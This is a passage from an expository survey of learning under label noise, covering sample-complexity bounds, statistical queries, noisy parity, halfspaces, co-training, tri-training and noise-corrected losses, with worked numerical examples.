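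The upper and lower bounds on the number of examples are therefore both proportional to d and to the inverse square of the edge. They also match in their 1/ε dependence, except for a possible factor of log(1/ε).

### The extra logarithm

Gentile and Helmbold proved that some classes need this extra factor. Their example is a class of rules that each label points between 0 and 1 as positive inside k intervals and negative elsewhere. This class has VC dimension 2k.

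They divide the line into k equal stretches and each stretch into 1/(4ε) equal pieces. The true rule marks exactly one piece in each stretch as positive. With ten stretches and ε = 0.01, each stretch has 25 pieces, so specifying the true rule takes 10 log₂ 25, or about 46 bits. With ε = 0.001, each stretch has 250 pieces, and the rule takes about 80 bits. A smaller tolerance therefore makes useful examples rarer and increases the number of bits the learner must determine.

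With clean labels, the lower bound remains of order d/ε despite the second effect. A single positive example reveals which piece is positive in its stretch. Such examples make up only a fraction 4ε of the data, but each supplies log₂(1/(4ε)) bits, which cancels the growth in the number of bits required.

With noisy labels, most positive labels are mistakes when ε is small. At a noise rate of 10% and ε = 0.001, true positives make up 0.4% of the examples, while about 10% are negatives that the labeller has marked positive. A positive label multiplies the odds for its piece by 0.9/0.1 = 9, but with 250 pieces in the stretch, that only raises them from 1:249 to 9:249, so the piece is still unlikely to be the right one. Each example supplies at most order ερ² bits, with no compensating logarithm, so the lower bound becomes

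order (d/(ερ²)) log(1/ε).

The result holds even under mild noise, as long as η stays above some fixed positive value, such as 1%. It also extends to other classes that can represent these intervals, including rectangles and halfspaces (rules that divide space with a flat boundary). Gentile and Helmbold note that Laird's bound, applied to a finite set of representative rules, gives a matching upper bound as ε shrinks, at least for a learner that knows how the inputs are distributed.

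Arunachalam and de Wolf report that Hanneke removed the logarithm from the upper bound for clean labels in 2016. So for some classes, even a little random noise changes how the number of examples needed grows as the required accuracy rises. The logarithm still matters much less than the edge, because log(1/ε) only slightly more than doubles as ε falls from 5% to 0.1%.

### Quantum examples

Arunachalam and de Wolf asked whether quantum data could reduce the number of examples needed. A quantum example is a superposition of all the inputs with their labels, in which each input's squared amplitude is its probability. Such examples sometimes help greatly, as with parity rules, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain yes-or-no attributes are "yes". If all combinations of n attributes are equally likely, a learner needs about n ordinary examples to identify the rule, but can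 find it with probability one half from a single quantum example.

This advantage depends on the distribution of inputs. When the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, Arunachalam and de Wolf found that a quantum learner needs as many examples as an ordinary one, up to a constant factor. Their lower bound for random classification noise is of order

d/((1 − 2η)²ε) + ln(1/δ)/((1 − 2η)²ε),

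which equals the best bound known for ordinary examples.

In the paper's noisy quantum example, each input appears with both labels, the right one with amplitude proportional to √(1 − η) and the wrong one with amplitude proportional to √η. The states for the two possible true labels of an input then have an overlap of 2√(η(1 − η)), where 0 means perfectly distinguishable and 1 means identical. This equals the √(1 − ρ²) in the derivation of the 1/ε upper bound. When 51% of labels are correct, the overlap is 0.9998. It is below 1 by about ρ²/2, so the square of the edge appears in this bound too. The paper states the bound without the full calculation, but the proof follows its detailed argument for clean labels, with the added inequality 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) ≤ (1 − 2η)².

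### Why some papers have no square

Other papers give a bound that seems to contradict these results. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) gives an error of order V/(nh) after n examples, apart from a logarithmic factor, where V is the VC dimension and h is a lower limit on the edge at every input. The learner therefore needs about V/(hs) examples to bring the error down to a given level s, with h to the first power rather than squared.

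The explanation is that they measure a different error. Their loss is the probability that a rule disagrees with the noisy label, minus the same probability for the best possible rule. We can call this the excess disagreement. Under a uniform noise rate, it is proportional to the rule's clean error e, as in the analysis of minimum disagreement:

s = (1 − 2η)e = ρe.

A learner that wants a clean error of ε has to reach an excess disagreement of ρε. Substituting this for s, and ρ for h, gives

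V/(hs) = V/(ρ × ρε) = V/(ερ²),

which is Simon's bound. Going the other way, putting ε = s/ρ into Simon's bound gives V/(ρs).

Massart and Nédélec also allow the edge to vary between inputs, provided it is always at least h. The excess disagreement is then at least h times the clean error, so their upper bound still converts to one of order V/(εh²), again with a logarithmic factor. Their lower bound converts exactly only when the edge is the same everywhere, a case Simon's bound already covers.

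The conversion also shows that the remaining logarithm does not depend separately on the edge. In their upper bound it is log(nh²/V), which is roughly log(1/ε) when n is about V/(εh²). Heavy noise therefore adds the factor 1/ρ² and no further logarithm. They also proved that halfspaces need this logarithm. Their lower bound for halfspaces contains a factor 1 − h, which vanishes when labels are clean. This is consistent with Gentile and Helmbold's finding that the logarithm comes from the noise.

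Later work on halfspaces follows the same convention. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) considers Gaussian inputs with d coordinates and gives the number of examples as order d/((1 − 2η)ε), ignoring computing time. The paper's efficient algorithm can need more examples. The learned rule must disagree with the noisy label with probability at most η + ε, so ε measures excess disagreement. If ε instead denotes clean error, the formula becomes d/((1 − 2η)²ε).

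| Source | Error the bound refers to | Bound as given, without logarithms | Bound for clean error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentile and Helmbold | Clean error ε | d/(ερ²) | d/(ερ²) |
| Arunachalam and de Wolf | Clean error ε | d/(ερ²) | d/(ερ²) |
| Massart and Nédélec | Excess disagreement s | d/(ρs) | d/(ερ²) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Excess disagreement s | d/(ρs) | d/(ερ²) |

Confusing excess disagreement with clean error can make a target meaningless. Suppose labels are 51% accurate and the target is an excess disagreement of at most 5%. A rule that is wrong on every input meets this target, because it disagrees with 51% of the labels, only 2 percentage points more than the true rule does. A clean error of 5% corresponds to an excess disagreement of 0.1%, so using 5% in the formula instead of 0.1% would underestimate the number of labels needed by a factor of 50.

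Excess disagreement suits Vapnik's aim of predicting the labels as given. A strong student has to find the right answers, so the measure to use is clean error, for which the number of examples needed includes the squared factor.

Zhang's bound for learners that can assume nothing about the noise has a third form, of order d/s². He also measures excess disagreement, and the labels in his hardest case have accuracy 1/2 + 2s, which is an edge of 4s. Substituting ρ = 4s into d/(ρs) gives d/(4s²). The worst noise for such a learner therefore has an edge only four times the excess disagreement allowed, so the learner can meet its target while still being wrong on a quarter of the inputs.

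## Running time under heavy noise, 1993 to 2023

The bounds so far apply to the number of labels and leave out computing time. Minimum disagreement needs close to the fewest possible labels, but it is NP-complete even for simple rules. A learner with limited time may need more labels than the bounds indicate, or may fail however many it has.

For most classes of rules that a program can learn quickly from clean labels, a general method from 1993 also works when the noise is near one half, and the number of labels it needs still grows as 1/ρ². Parity functions are the main known exception.

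### Learning from averages

Angluin and Laird's algorithm for k-CNF formulas measures how often each clause conflicts with the labels, and one wrong label barely changes that frequency. In 1993, Kearns generalized this idea into a model of learning from statistical queries. A learner in this model chooses a tolerance τ and a yes-or-no question about a labelled example, such as "does this email contain the word 'invoice', and is it spam?" It never sees individual examples, but receives the probability that the answer is yes for a random, correctly labelled example, with an error of at most τ. An efficient learner may ask only a polynomial number of questions, and 1/τ must be polynomial too.

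With clean labels, a program can answer such a question by drawing a sample and counting. Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(2/δ)/(2τ²) examples keep the error within τ with probability 1 − δ. For a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 examples.

With noisy labels, the count is biased, but a learner that knows η can correct it. Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, give a simpler correction than Kearns's original one. Let P be the probability of a yes with the true label, and Q the probability of a yes with the true label reversed. The learner can estimate two quantities from noisy examples: A, the probability of a yes with the noisy label, and B, the probability of a yes after reversing the noisy label. They satisfy

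A = (1 − η)P + ηQ,

B = ηP + (1 − η)Q.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtracting, removes Q:

P = ((1 − η)A − ηB) / (1 − 2η).

Suppose 40% of emails contain "invoice", and three quarters of those are spam. Then P = 0.30 and Q = 0.10. If the labels are 51% accurate, A is 0.202 and B is 0.198. The formula gives (0.10302 − 0.09702)/0.02 = 0.30, which equals P. All the information about the true labels is in the small difference between 0.202 and 0.198, so A and B have to be very accurate.

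The number of examples follows from looking at the correction one example at a time. An email with "invoice" and a spam label contributes 0.51/0.02 = 25.5 to the average, one with "invoice" and a non-spam label contributes −24.5, and every other email contributes 0. Later methods that correct a classifier's loss function for label noise use the same weights. The contributions span a range of 1/ρ = 50 instead of 1, and the number of examples in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range. A query therefore takes

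m = ln(2/δ) / (2τ²ρ²)

examples, or about 46 million for the same tolerance and confidence at 51% accuracy. That is 2,500 times the number for clean labels.

A learner can use one sample to estimate the answers to a whole list of statistical queries, and the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Kearns concluded that any class that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently under random classification noise, at any noise rate below one half. He found that this covers nearly every class known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels. For example, to learn a halfspace through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the learner can ask how often the labels agree with each of n reference halfspaces. The rate of disagreement between two halfspaces is proportional to the angle between them,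 so the answers determine the direction of the true one.

### What speed costs in examples

Aslam and Decatur describe a statistical query learner for rules that require some subset of n conditions to hold. For each condition, the learner uses a query with tolerance ε/(2n) to estimate how often the condition fails on a positive example. This frequency is zero for every condition in the true rule, so the learner keeps each condition whose estimate is at most ε/(2n). Each condition kept by mistake adds at most ε/n to the error, so the total error is at most ε.

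With 20 conditions and ε = δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.00125. The formula above gives 2.1 million clean examples for all 20 questions, or about 5.3 billion examples when only 51% of the labels are correct. Minimum disagreement needs 1.68 million at that accuracy, about 3,200 times fewer, but it must compare a million rules. With 100 conditions, the query learner needs answers to 100 questions, while a search through all the rules would take impractically long.

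Both counts grow as 1/ρ². The query learner needs so many more examples because its tolerance must be small compared with ε, and the number of examples grows as the inverse square of the tolerance. For clean labels, Aslam and Decatur reduced this number by specifying the accuracy of each answer relative to its size, so that rare events take fewer examples to measure. This doesn't help under heavy noise, because wrong labels make rare events look common.

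### When the noise rate is unknown or changes

The correction divides by 1 − 2η, so a small error in η can change the result a lot. In the email example, a learner that assumed η = 0.495 instead of 0.49 would calculate 0.40 instead of 0.30. The learner can't first find η by looking for the lowest disagreement rate, because that again means searching through all the rules.

Kearns's solution is to have the learner run its whole algorithm once for each of many values of η, using the same estimates of the noisy averages each time. One run is likely to use a value close enough to the true one. The learner then tests the resulting rules on new noisy examples and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. This test is quick because there is only one rule for each value.

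Kearns spaced the guesses at intervals of order τρ² to keep the multiplier 1/(1 − 2η) correct to within τ. Aslam and Decatur showed that a guess can be off by order τρ, because the multiplier is applied to a quantity no larger than about ρ, so only its relative error matters. The guesses can therefore be far apart when η is small and closer together near one half, which lowers their number from order 1/(τρ²) to order (1/τ) ln(1/ρ). Ignoring constants, with a tolerance of 0.01 and labels that are correct 51% of the time, Kearns's method would take 250,000 runs and Aslam and Decatur's about 390.

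The saving matters most for a learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers, because different guesses of η then lead to different questions. Kearns's method had to process a sample of order 1/ρ² up to 1/ρ² times, so its running time grew as 1/ρ⁴. Aslam and Decatur reduced this to 1/ρ², up to logarithmic factors. No method can do better, because Simon's lower bound shows that the learner has to read that many examples.

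Kearns also allowed the noise rate to vary over time, as when a faulty system produces a burst of wrong labels. If the timing of the errors doesn't depend on the inputs and the average rate stays below one half, the learner can shuffle its examples before using them so that the burst looks like ordinary random noise.

### Parity functions

The label of a parity function over n attributes is determined by a hidden subset of them. With clean labels, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per attribute for whether it belongs to the subset. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to identify the subset, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

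A moderate number of noisy labels is also enough to determine the parity. If all inputs are equally likely, any two different parities disagree on exactly half of them. Putting this into the earlier 1/ε bound for minimum disagreement gives about 4 ln(2ⁿ/δ)/ρ² labels, which is of order n/ρ². For 100 attributes and labels that are 51% accurate, about 720,000 examples are enough for 95% confidence, and the information bound shows that at least 330,000 are necessary.

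Nobody knows how to find the correct parity quickly. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities of 100 attributes, and checking a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years. Another approach is to pick 100 examples and solve their equations, which works only if all 100 labels are right. When the labels are 90% accurate, this happens about once in 38,000 attempts, which is practical. At 51% accuracy, it happens about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

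Solving the equations from noisy labels fails because the method adds examples together, and each addition shrinks the edge. If a right label has value +1 and a wrong one −1, the average value of a label is ρ. The sum of k labels modulo 2 is right when an even number of them are wrong, which happens when the product of their values is +1. Since the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the sum has edge ρᵏ.

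| Accuracy of labels | Edge of one label | Sum of two | Sum of four | Sum of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.0039 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

If each label is correct 51% of the time, reading one bit from sums of four labels would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ independent sums by the coin formula. Solving 100 equations directly typically combines around 50 labels for each unknown, which leaves an edge of about 10⁻⁸⁵.

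Statistical queries don't help either. Kearns proved that no efficient learner can find parities with them, without relying on any unproven assumption about computing. His proof shows that the answer to a fixed query has variance at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across the 2ⁿ possible parities of n attributes, so almost every parity gives nearly the same answer. By Chebyshev's inequality, with 100 attributes and a tolerance of 0.001, one query can rule out at most a fraction 2 × 10⁻²⁵ of the parities, so nearly all of them would remain possible after a trillion queries.

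Parities are hard to learn from noisy labels because a parity that is wrong in one attribute fits the labels no better than one that is wrong in fifty. When 51% of the labels are correct, the true parity disagrees with 49% of them and every other parity disagrees with 50%. A learner can't improve a parity step by step, because no change lowers its disagreement rate until the parity is exactly right.

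### Adding a few examples at a time

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method, published in 2003 in *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the statistical query model*. It solves the equations using sums of as few labels as possible and makes up for this with an enormous supply of examples. The learner divides the n attributes into a blocks of b attributes each and proceeds as follows:

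1. Group the examples by their values in the first block. There are 2ᵇ possible groups.
2. Add pairs of examples from the same group. Their values in the first block cancel, so each sum involves only the remaining blocks.
3. Repeat with each further block until only the last one is left.
4. Find sums in which a single attribute remains. The label of such a sum is a noisy vote on whether that attribute belongs to the hidden subset, and the learner takes the majority.

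Each final sum combines 2ᵃ⁻¹ labels, so its edge is ρ^(2ᵃ⁻¹), and the vote takes about 1/ρ^(2ᵃ) sums. Only about one sum in 2ᵇ has the required form, so the algorithm needs around 2ᵇ/ρ^(2ᵃ) examples and as many computing steps, leaving out smaller factors. Using more blocks makes 2ᵇ smaller but weakens the final votes. For a fixed noise rate, choosing about ½ log₂ n blocks brings both totals to 2^(O(n/log n)). This is less than the 2ⁿ steps of a full search, but still far from polynomial.

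With 100 attributes and 90% label accuracy, the best choice is four blocks of 25, for which the formula gives about a billion. At 51% accuracy, the best choice is two blocks of 50, and the formula gives about 7 × 10²¹. The factor 1/ρ² is 1,600 times larger at 51% accuracy than at 90%, but the algorithm's running time is several trillion times larger. For parities, heavy noise increases running time far more than it increases the number of labels needed to determine the answer.

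The same paper showed that some problems can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not with statistical queries. One example is learning parities that can use only the first k of n attributes, with k about log n × log log n. At a fixed noise rate, the method takes 2^(O(k/log k)) time, which is polynomial in n. A statistical query learner would need around 2ᵏ queries, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

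Nobody has proved that noisy parities are hard for every algorithm, although cryptographers have designed schemes whose security depends on it. In 2019, Zvika Brakerski, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Daniel Wichs gave some evidence of hardness for noise rates of the form 1/2 − 1/poly(n), where the edge shrinks as a power of 1/n. They proved that an efficient algorithm for parities with this much noise could also be used to recover a codeword in which a small fraction of the digits, about (log n)²/n, are wrong. This would work for every pattern of that many errors and for every balanced code, meaning one whose nonzero codewords contain roughly as many ones as zeros.

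The proof uses the decay of the edge. Each digit of the codeword is one equation about the hidden message. Adding about n/log n randomly chosen equations produces a new equation that looks like a random parity example. Each original equation has an edge of about 1 − 2(log n)²/n. The new equation's edge is the product of these edges, about e^(−2 log n), or 1/n², so the new examples have the kind of noise that the parity algorithm handles.

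This is weak evidence, because known algorithms already solve the decoding problem in only slightly more than polynomial time. The theorem alone would therefore not make a fast method for very noisy parities very surprising. Research on this approach to learning parity with noise (LPN) continues. *Limitations of the decoding-to-LPN reduction via code smoothing* (2024) examines its limits, and *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) concerns lower noise rates.

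### Halfspaces

Parities are an extreme case, and halfspaces are closer to practical machine learning. Efficient algorithms have long been able to learn halfspaces from noisy labels, but they need more examples than the information bounds require. Two papers from 2023 investigated whether efficient learning requires these extra examples.

Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, consider inputs of length 1 that all lie at least a distance γ, the margin, from the true boundary. Their algorithm keeps a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x. With the noisy label y written as +1 or −1, it calculates

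½[(1 − 2η) sign(w·x) − y]x

for each example, and then moves w a small step in the direction opposite to the average.

On average, y is 1 − 2η times the true label. Inputs that w classifies correctly therefore contribute nothing on average, while those it misclassifies move w towards the true boundary with a strength proportional to ρ. The individual labels also add random errors, which must average out to less than about ργε, and this takes on the order of 1/(ργε)² examples. Because these errors come from all the labels, including those for inputs that w already classifies correctly, they increase the number needed by an extra factor of 1/ε, as in Angluin and Laird's first bound.

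Diakonikolas and colleagues' paper on Gaussian inputs also uses the probability p of the rarer true label. The table below gives both papers' results, converted from excess disagreement to clean error ε, without constants or logarithms. It assumes p is greater than ε, since otherwise a learner could achieve error ε by giving every input the same label.

| | Margin γ | Gaussian inputs with d coordinates |
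|---|---|---|
| Enough for a learner with unlimited time | 1/(ρ²γ²ε) | d/(ρ²ε) |
| Enough for the efficient algorithm | 1/(ρ²γ²ε²) | d/(ρ²ε) + d/(ρ²p²) |
| Needed by efficient statistical query learners, at η = 1/3 | 1/(√γ ε²) | √d/p² |

For a Gaussian halfspace that splits the inputs evenly, the efficient algorithm needs hardly more examples than the minimum possible. It needs many more when one label is rare. With 100 coordinates, labels that are correct 51% of the time and a target error of 1% on clean labels, the minimum is on the order of 25 million examples. If only 2% of inputs are truly positive, the efficient algorithm needs about 650 million.

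The algorithm uses most of these examples to find a rough initial direction for the boundary. When labels are 51% accurate, 2.08% of the inputs labelled positive really are positive, compared with 2% of all inputs, so the labels give very little information about where the true positives lie. Once the algorithm has a rough direction, it uses only inputs in a narrow band around its current boundary, and the extra factor disappears.

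The lower bounds in the last row suggest that the gap is real. Both papers prove them using many halfspaces that each mark a small region as positive and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Like parities, these halfspaces are almost uncorrelated, so a statistical query learner needs either a very small tolerance or an enormous number of queries. The bounds also apply to methods based on low-degree polynomials of the data, but another kind of fast algorithm might beat them. They also leave some room for better statistical query learners. For margin halfspaces, the lower bound exceeds the optimum only when ε is below about γ^(3/2), or 3% for a margin of 0.1.

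The gap in these results is mainly in the dependence on ε. In terms of clean error, both efficient algorithms need a number of examples that grows as 1/ρ², which no learner can avoid, so limited computing time doesn't raise the exponent on the edge ρ for halfspaces. The statistical query lower bounds are less informative about heavy noise because their proofs fix η at 1/3. They leave open whether an efficient learner's sample size must grow as the product of 1/ρ² and 1/ε². For example, an algorithm using on the order of 1/(ρ²ε) + 1/ε² examples would need far fewer near one half and would not contradict these bounds.

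### Noise that varies between inputs

In *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) allow the noise rate to vary between inputs, up to a maximum of η. Their efficient algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, where ε is now the amount by which the disagreement rate may exceed η. The dependence on γ and ε is the same as for uniform noise, but the algorithm guarantees only a disagreement rate of at most η + ε, even if the true rule's rate is much lower. Earlier work gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general.

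This guarantee means little when η is near one half. Suppose half the inputs have clean labels and the other half have labels that are 51% accurate. The true rule disagrees with 24.5% of the labels, but the guarantee allows at least 49%. A rule that is wrong on every input in the noisy half has a disagreement rate only 1 percentage point higher than the true rule's. It could also be wrong on nearly half of the clean inputs, and so on 73.5% of all inputs, and still meet the guarantee. Minimum disagreement would find a good rule from these labels, so the obstacle is computing time.

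Variation in the noise rate can also help if the mistakes are concentrated near the boundary. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, return to the case where one true label is rare. Their method finds a rough direction by averaging only the inputs with the rarer observed label. With uniform noise, wrongly labelled inputs from everywhere dominate this average. If labels become more reliable further from the boundary, most wrongly labelled inputs lie near it. The boundary is far from the centre of the data in this setting, so even these inputs point the average in the right direction.

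They use this in a two-stage procedure. The first stage takes about d/p labels from careful labellers, whose answers may be close to random near the boundary but improve away from it. The second stage takes about d/ε + 1/ε² labels with a uniform noise rate. When d is large, the second stage matches the information-theoretic optimum in its dependence on d and ε. The 2023 lower bound doesn't apply because it assumes the learner sees only uniformly noisy labels. A modest number of labels with a better pattern of errors can therefore remove the extra computational requirement. However, the theorem treats η as fixed and doesn't show how the second stage grows as η approaches one half.

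## Weak classifiers used as labellers, 1998 to 2013

In Angluin and Laird's model, wrong labels come from a careless person or a faulty process. In the late 1990s, researchers began applying the same theory to labels produced by another program. The web supplied huge numbers of unlabelled examples, and even a crude classifier could label them at almost no cost. If its mistakes behaved like random flips, a better learner could average them out.

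### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, found a condition under which the mistakes behave this way. Their example is a program that recognises the home pages of university courses. Each page has two descriptions, or views: the words on the page and the words in the links to it. They assume that either view alone is enough to classify every page correctly, given enough labels. In co-training, a classifier that sees one view labels examples for a learner that sees the other.

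The first classifier can be as simple as checking whether the word "handouts" appears on the page. Blum and Mitchell call such a rule a weakly useful predictor if, for some margin g that is not negligibly small, it meets two conditions:

- It labels at least a fraction g of all pages positive.
- Pages it labels positive are more likely to be course pages than pages in general, by at least g.

Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, and the word "handouts" appears on 5% of pages, half of which are course pages. The word then meets both conditions with g = 0.05, although it misses most course pages.

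The theorem also requires the two views to be conditionally independent given the true label. Among course pages, the words on a page must not help predict the words in its links, and the same must hold among other pages. A learner that sees only the links then can't tell which course pages contain "handouts". Given the links, every course page has the same probability α of getting the wrong label, and every other page has the same probability β. This is class-conditional noise, which differs from random classification noise only in having a separate flip rate for each class.

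Without this independence, the mistakes could follow a pattern that the learner can detect, as they may when a language model learns from a weaker one. For example, if course pages with handouts tended to have links reading "lecture notes", the learner could learn to identify pages with lecture notes instead of course pages.

In the example, the word finds 2.5 of the 22 course pages in every 100 pages, so α is 0.886. It wrongly marks 2.5 of the other 78, so β is 0.032. The edge is now the difference between the chances of a positive label for a course page and for any other page:

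(1 − α) − β = 1 − α − β.

The edge equals 1 − 2η when both flip rates are η, and here it is 0.082. Let p be the share of pages that are course pages, c the share the predictor marks positive, and q the share of those marked pages that are course pages. The edge is then c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)). Since c and q − p are both at least g, and p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the edge is at least 4g². The number of examples needed can therefore grow as 1/g⁴.

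### From unequal flip rates to equal ones

A learner designed for a single noise rate can still use these labels if it adds some noise of its own. When α is larger than β, it changes each negative label to positive with probability (α − β)/(1 + α − β). Both classes then have the noise rate η = α/(1 + α − β), and

1 − 2η = (1 − α − β)/(1 + α − β).

In the example, the learner changes 46% of the negative labels. The noise rate becomes 0.478 and the edge 0.044, so the word "handouts" is equivalent to a labeller that is right 52.2% of the time. With a million candidate rules for the links and ε = δ = 0.05, the earlier 1/ε bound gives a sample size of about 350,000 unlabelled pages. If the learner knows α and β, it needs no human labels for those pages. The accurate link classifier can then label pages for a learner that reads their text.

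If the flip rates are unknown, the learner can try many amounts of flipping, much as Kearns's learner tries many values of η. But it can't then pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest original labels, because that rule may be useless when the flip rates differ. In the example, the true rule disagrees with 22% of the original labels, while a rule that calls every page negative disagrees with only 5%.

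Blum and Mitchell therefore compare rules by adding two rates: how often a rule predicts "negative" when the label is positive, and how often it predicts "positive" when the label is negative. The true rule scores 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71, while the all-negative rule scores 1. This total increases linearly with the same total measured on true labels, so it ranks the rules correctly.

An extended version of their paper adds that the number of examples needed also depends on how rare the rarer class is. In an extreme case, 30% of examples are labelled positive, whatever their features. Every example could be positive with α = 0.7, or every example could be negative with β = 0.3, and no amount of data would distinguish these cases.

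### How plausible the independence is

Blum and Mitchell describe the independence assumption as somewhat plausible, since different people usually write a page and the links to it, but they point out that their own theorem makes it less so. Under the assumption, any course page text can occur with any course link text. If we connect every page text to the link texts that occur with it, the course pages form one connected group and the other pages form another. Unlabelled data alone can reveal the two groups, so the weak predictor only has to indicate which one is positive. The assumption is therefore less plausible, because few real problems are likely to divide into two such groups.

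The extended paper relaxes the other assumption, that both views always give the same answer. If the page text and the links sometimes disagree but remain independent in the required sense, a weak predictor's edge on the links is its edge on the page text multiplied by the edge of the page text's correct answer as a label for the links. Suppose half the pages are positive according to each view, and the views disagree on 10% of pages, equally often in each direction. The page text's correct answer then has an edge of 0.8 as a label for the links. A weak predictor with edge 0.1 on the page text therefore has edge 0.08 on the links, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples.

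Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They gave the program 12 labelled pages, set aside 263 for testing and left the rest unlabelled. In each of 30 rounds, a page classifier and a link classifier each labelled the page it rated most likely to be positive and the three it rated most likely to be negative. Both classifiers then trained on all the labels collected so far.

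| Classifier | Error with 12 labels | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Calling every page negative gives an error of 22%. The results are averages over five random splits of one dataset, and Blum and Mitchell call for further experiments.

The theorem uses the weak predictor's answers on all examples, but the program in the experiment added at most 240 labels. That is far too few to average out nearly random ones, so the program relied on choosing labels that were probably right. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester later described the early theory as only loosely related to the algorithms that worked in practice, and proved an error bound that accounts for confidence and agreement between classifiers.

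### A score for machine-made labels

*Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data* (Goldman and Zhou, 2000) proposed a form of co-training that doesn't need two natural views of the data, which many datasets lack. It uses two learning algorithms whose rules divide the inputs into groups, as a decision tree does with its leaves. *Tri-training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) uses three classifiers trained from the same labelled examples. When two of them agree on the label of an unlabelled example, that label can be used to train the third.

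Without independent views, there is no guarantee that these labels will help, so the program needs a way to decide whether to accept them. *Tri-Training* follows Goldman and Zhou in using Angluin and Laird's bound for this. If a learner has exactly the number of examples the bound requires, then

m = c/(ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where c depends on the number of rules and the confidence required. Rearranging gives

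c/ε² = m(1 − 2η)².

A larger value of m(1 − 2η)² therefore means a smaller guaranteed error. The program adds a batch of machine-labelled examples only if the batch raises this value, and stops when no batch would.

For example, 100 clean labels have a score of 100. Adding 300 labels that are 80% accurate gives 400 labels with a noise rate of 0.15, and the score rises to 400 × 0.7² = 196. If the new labels are only 60% accurate, the noise rate is 0.3 and the score falls to 64, so the program should reject them.

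More generally, adding k labels with edge ρ to n clean ones changes the score from n to (n + kρ)²/(n + k). A batch of any size raises the score if the added labels are at least 75% accurate. Below that accuracy, the batch needs more than n(1 − 2ρ)/ρ² labels. With 100 clean labels, the batch needs more than 1,500 labels at 60% accuracy and more than 240,000 at 51%.

Small batches of poor labels lower the score only because the score gives every label equal weight. If the learner weighted each label by its edge, the score would be n + kρ², which rises with every added label. The 300 labels with 60% accuracy would then raise the score from 100 to 112 instead of lowering it to 64.

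Using the score as a stopping rule is a heuristic, because Angluin and Laird's bound assumes random errors and a learner that minimises disagreement. Classifiers trained on the same few examples tend to make the same mistakes. If two of them share a mistake, they pass the wrong label to the third, and the score doesn't account for this. The score also requires an estimate of the noise rate. Checking a labeller's answers against n clean labels measures its edge with a typical error of about 1/√n, so measuring an edge of 0.02 to within 0.01 would take about 10,000 clean labels, whereas 336 would be enough to choose among a million rules directly.

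### The exchange rate between noisy datasets

If errors are random, the same score can be used to calculate how many labels of one accuracy are equivalent to a given number of another. A thousand labels with 70% accuracy have an edge of 0.4 and a score of 160. The table shows how many labels are needed at other accuracies to reach the same score.

| Accuracy of labels | Edge ρ | Labels worth 1,000 at 70% |
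|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 160 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 250 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 444 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 4,000 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 16,000 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 400,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 40 million |

By this measure, 400,000 labels at 51% accuracy are equivalent to 1,000 labels at 70%. The 400,000 becomes 417,000 under the 1/ε bound and 411,000 if labels are compared by information capacity. The three measures differ more when noisy labels are compared with clean ones. A thousand labels at 70% accuracy are equivalent to 160 clean labels by the first measure, 119 by information capacity and 83 by the 1/ε bound.

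### Correcting the loss

Co-training and tri-training treat noisy labels as ordinary ones. Another approach is to change the loss that the learner minimises. Most practical classifiers output a number t whose sign is the prediction, and training minimises a loss ℓ(t, y) that is small when t agrees strongly with the label y. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ty)), is a common choice.

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to construct a corrected loss whose average over noisy labels equals the original loss on the true label. Let L₊ be the corrected loss when the observed label is positive and L₋ when it is negative. A positive example keeps its label with probability 1 − α, and a negative one with probability 1 − β, so the averages must satisfy

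(1 − α)L₊ + αL₋ = ℓ(t, +1),

βL₊ + (1 − β)L₋ = ℓ(t, −1).

Solving these two equations gives

L₊ = ((1 − β)ℓ(t, +1) − αℓ(t, −1)) / (1 − α − β),

L₋ = ((1 − α)ℓ(t, −1) − βℓ(t, +1)) / (1 − α − β).

With equal flip rates, these are the weights from Aslam and Decatur's correction of statistical queries, which are 25.5 and −24.5 at 51% accuracy.

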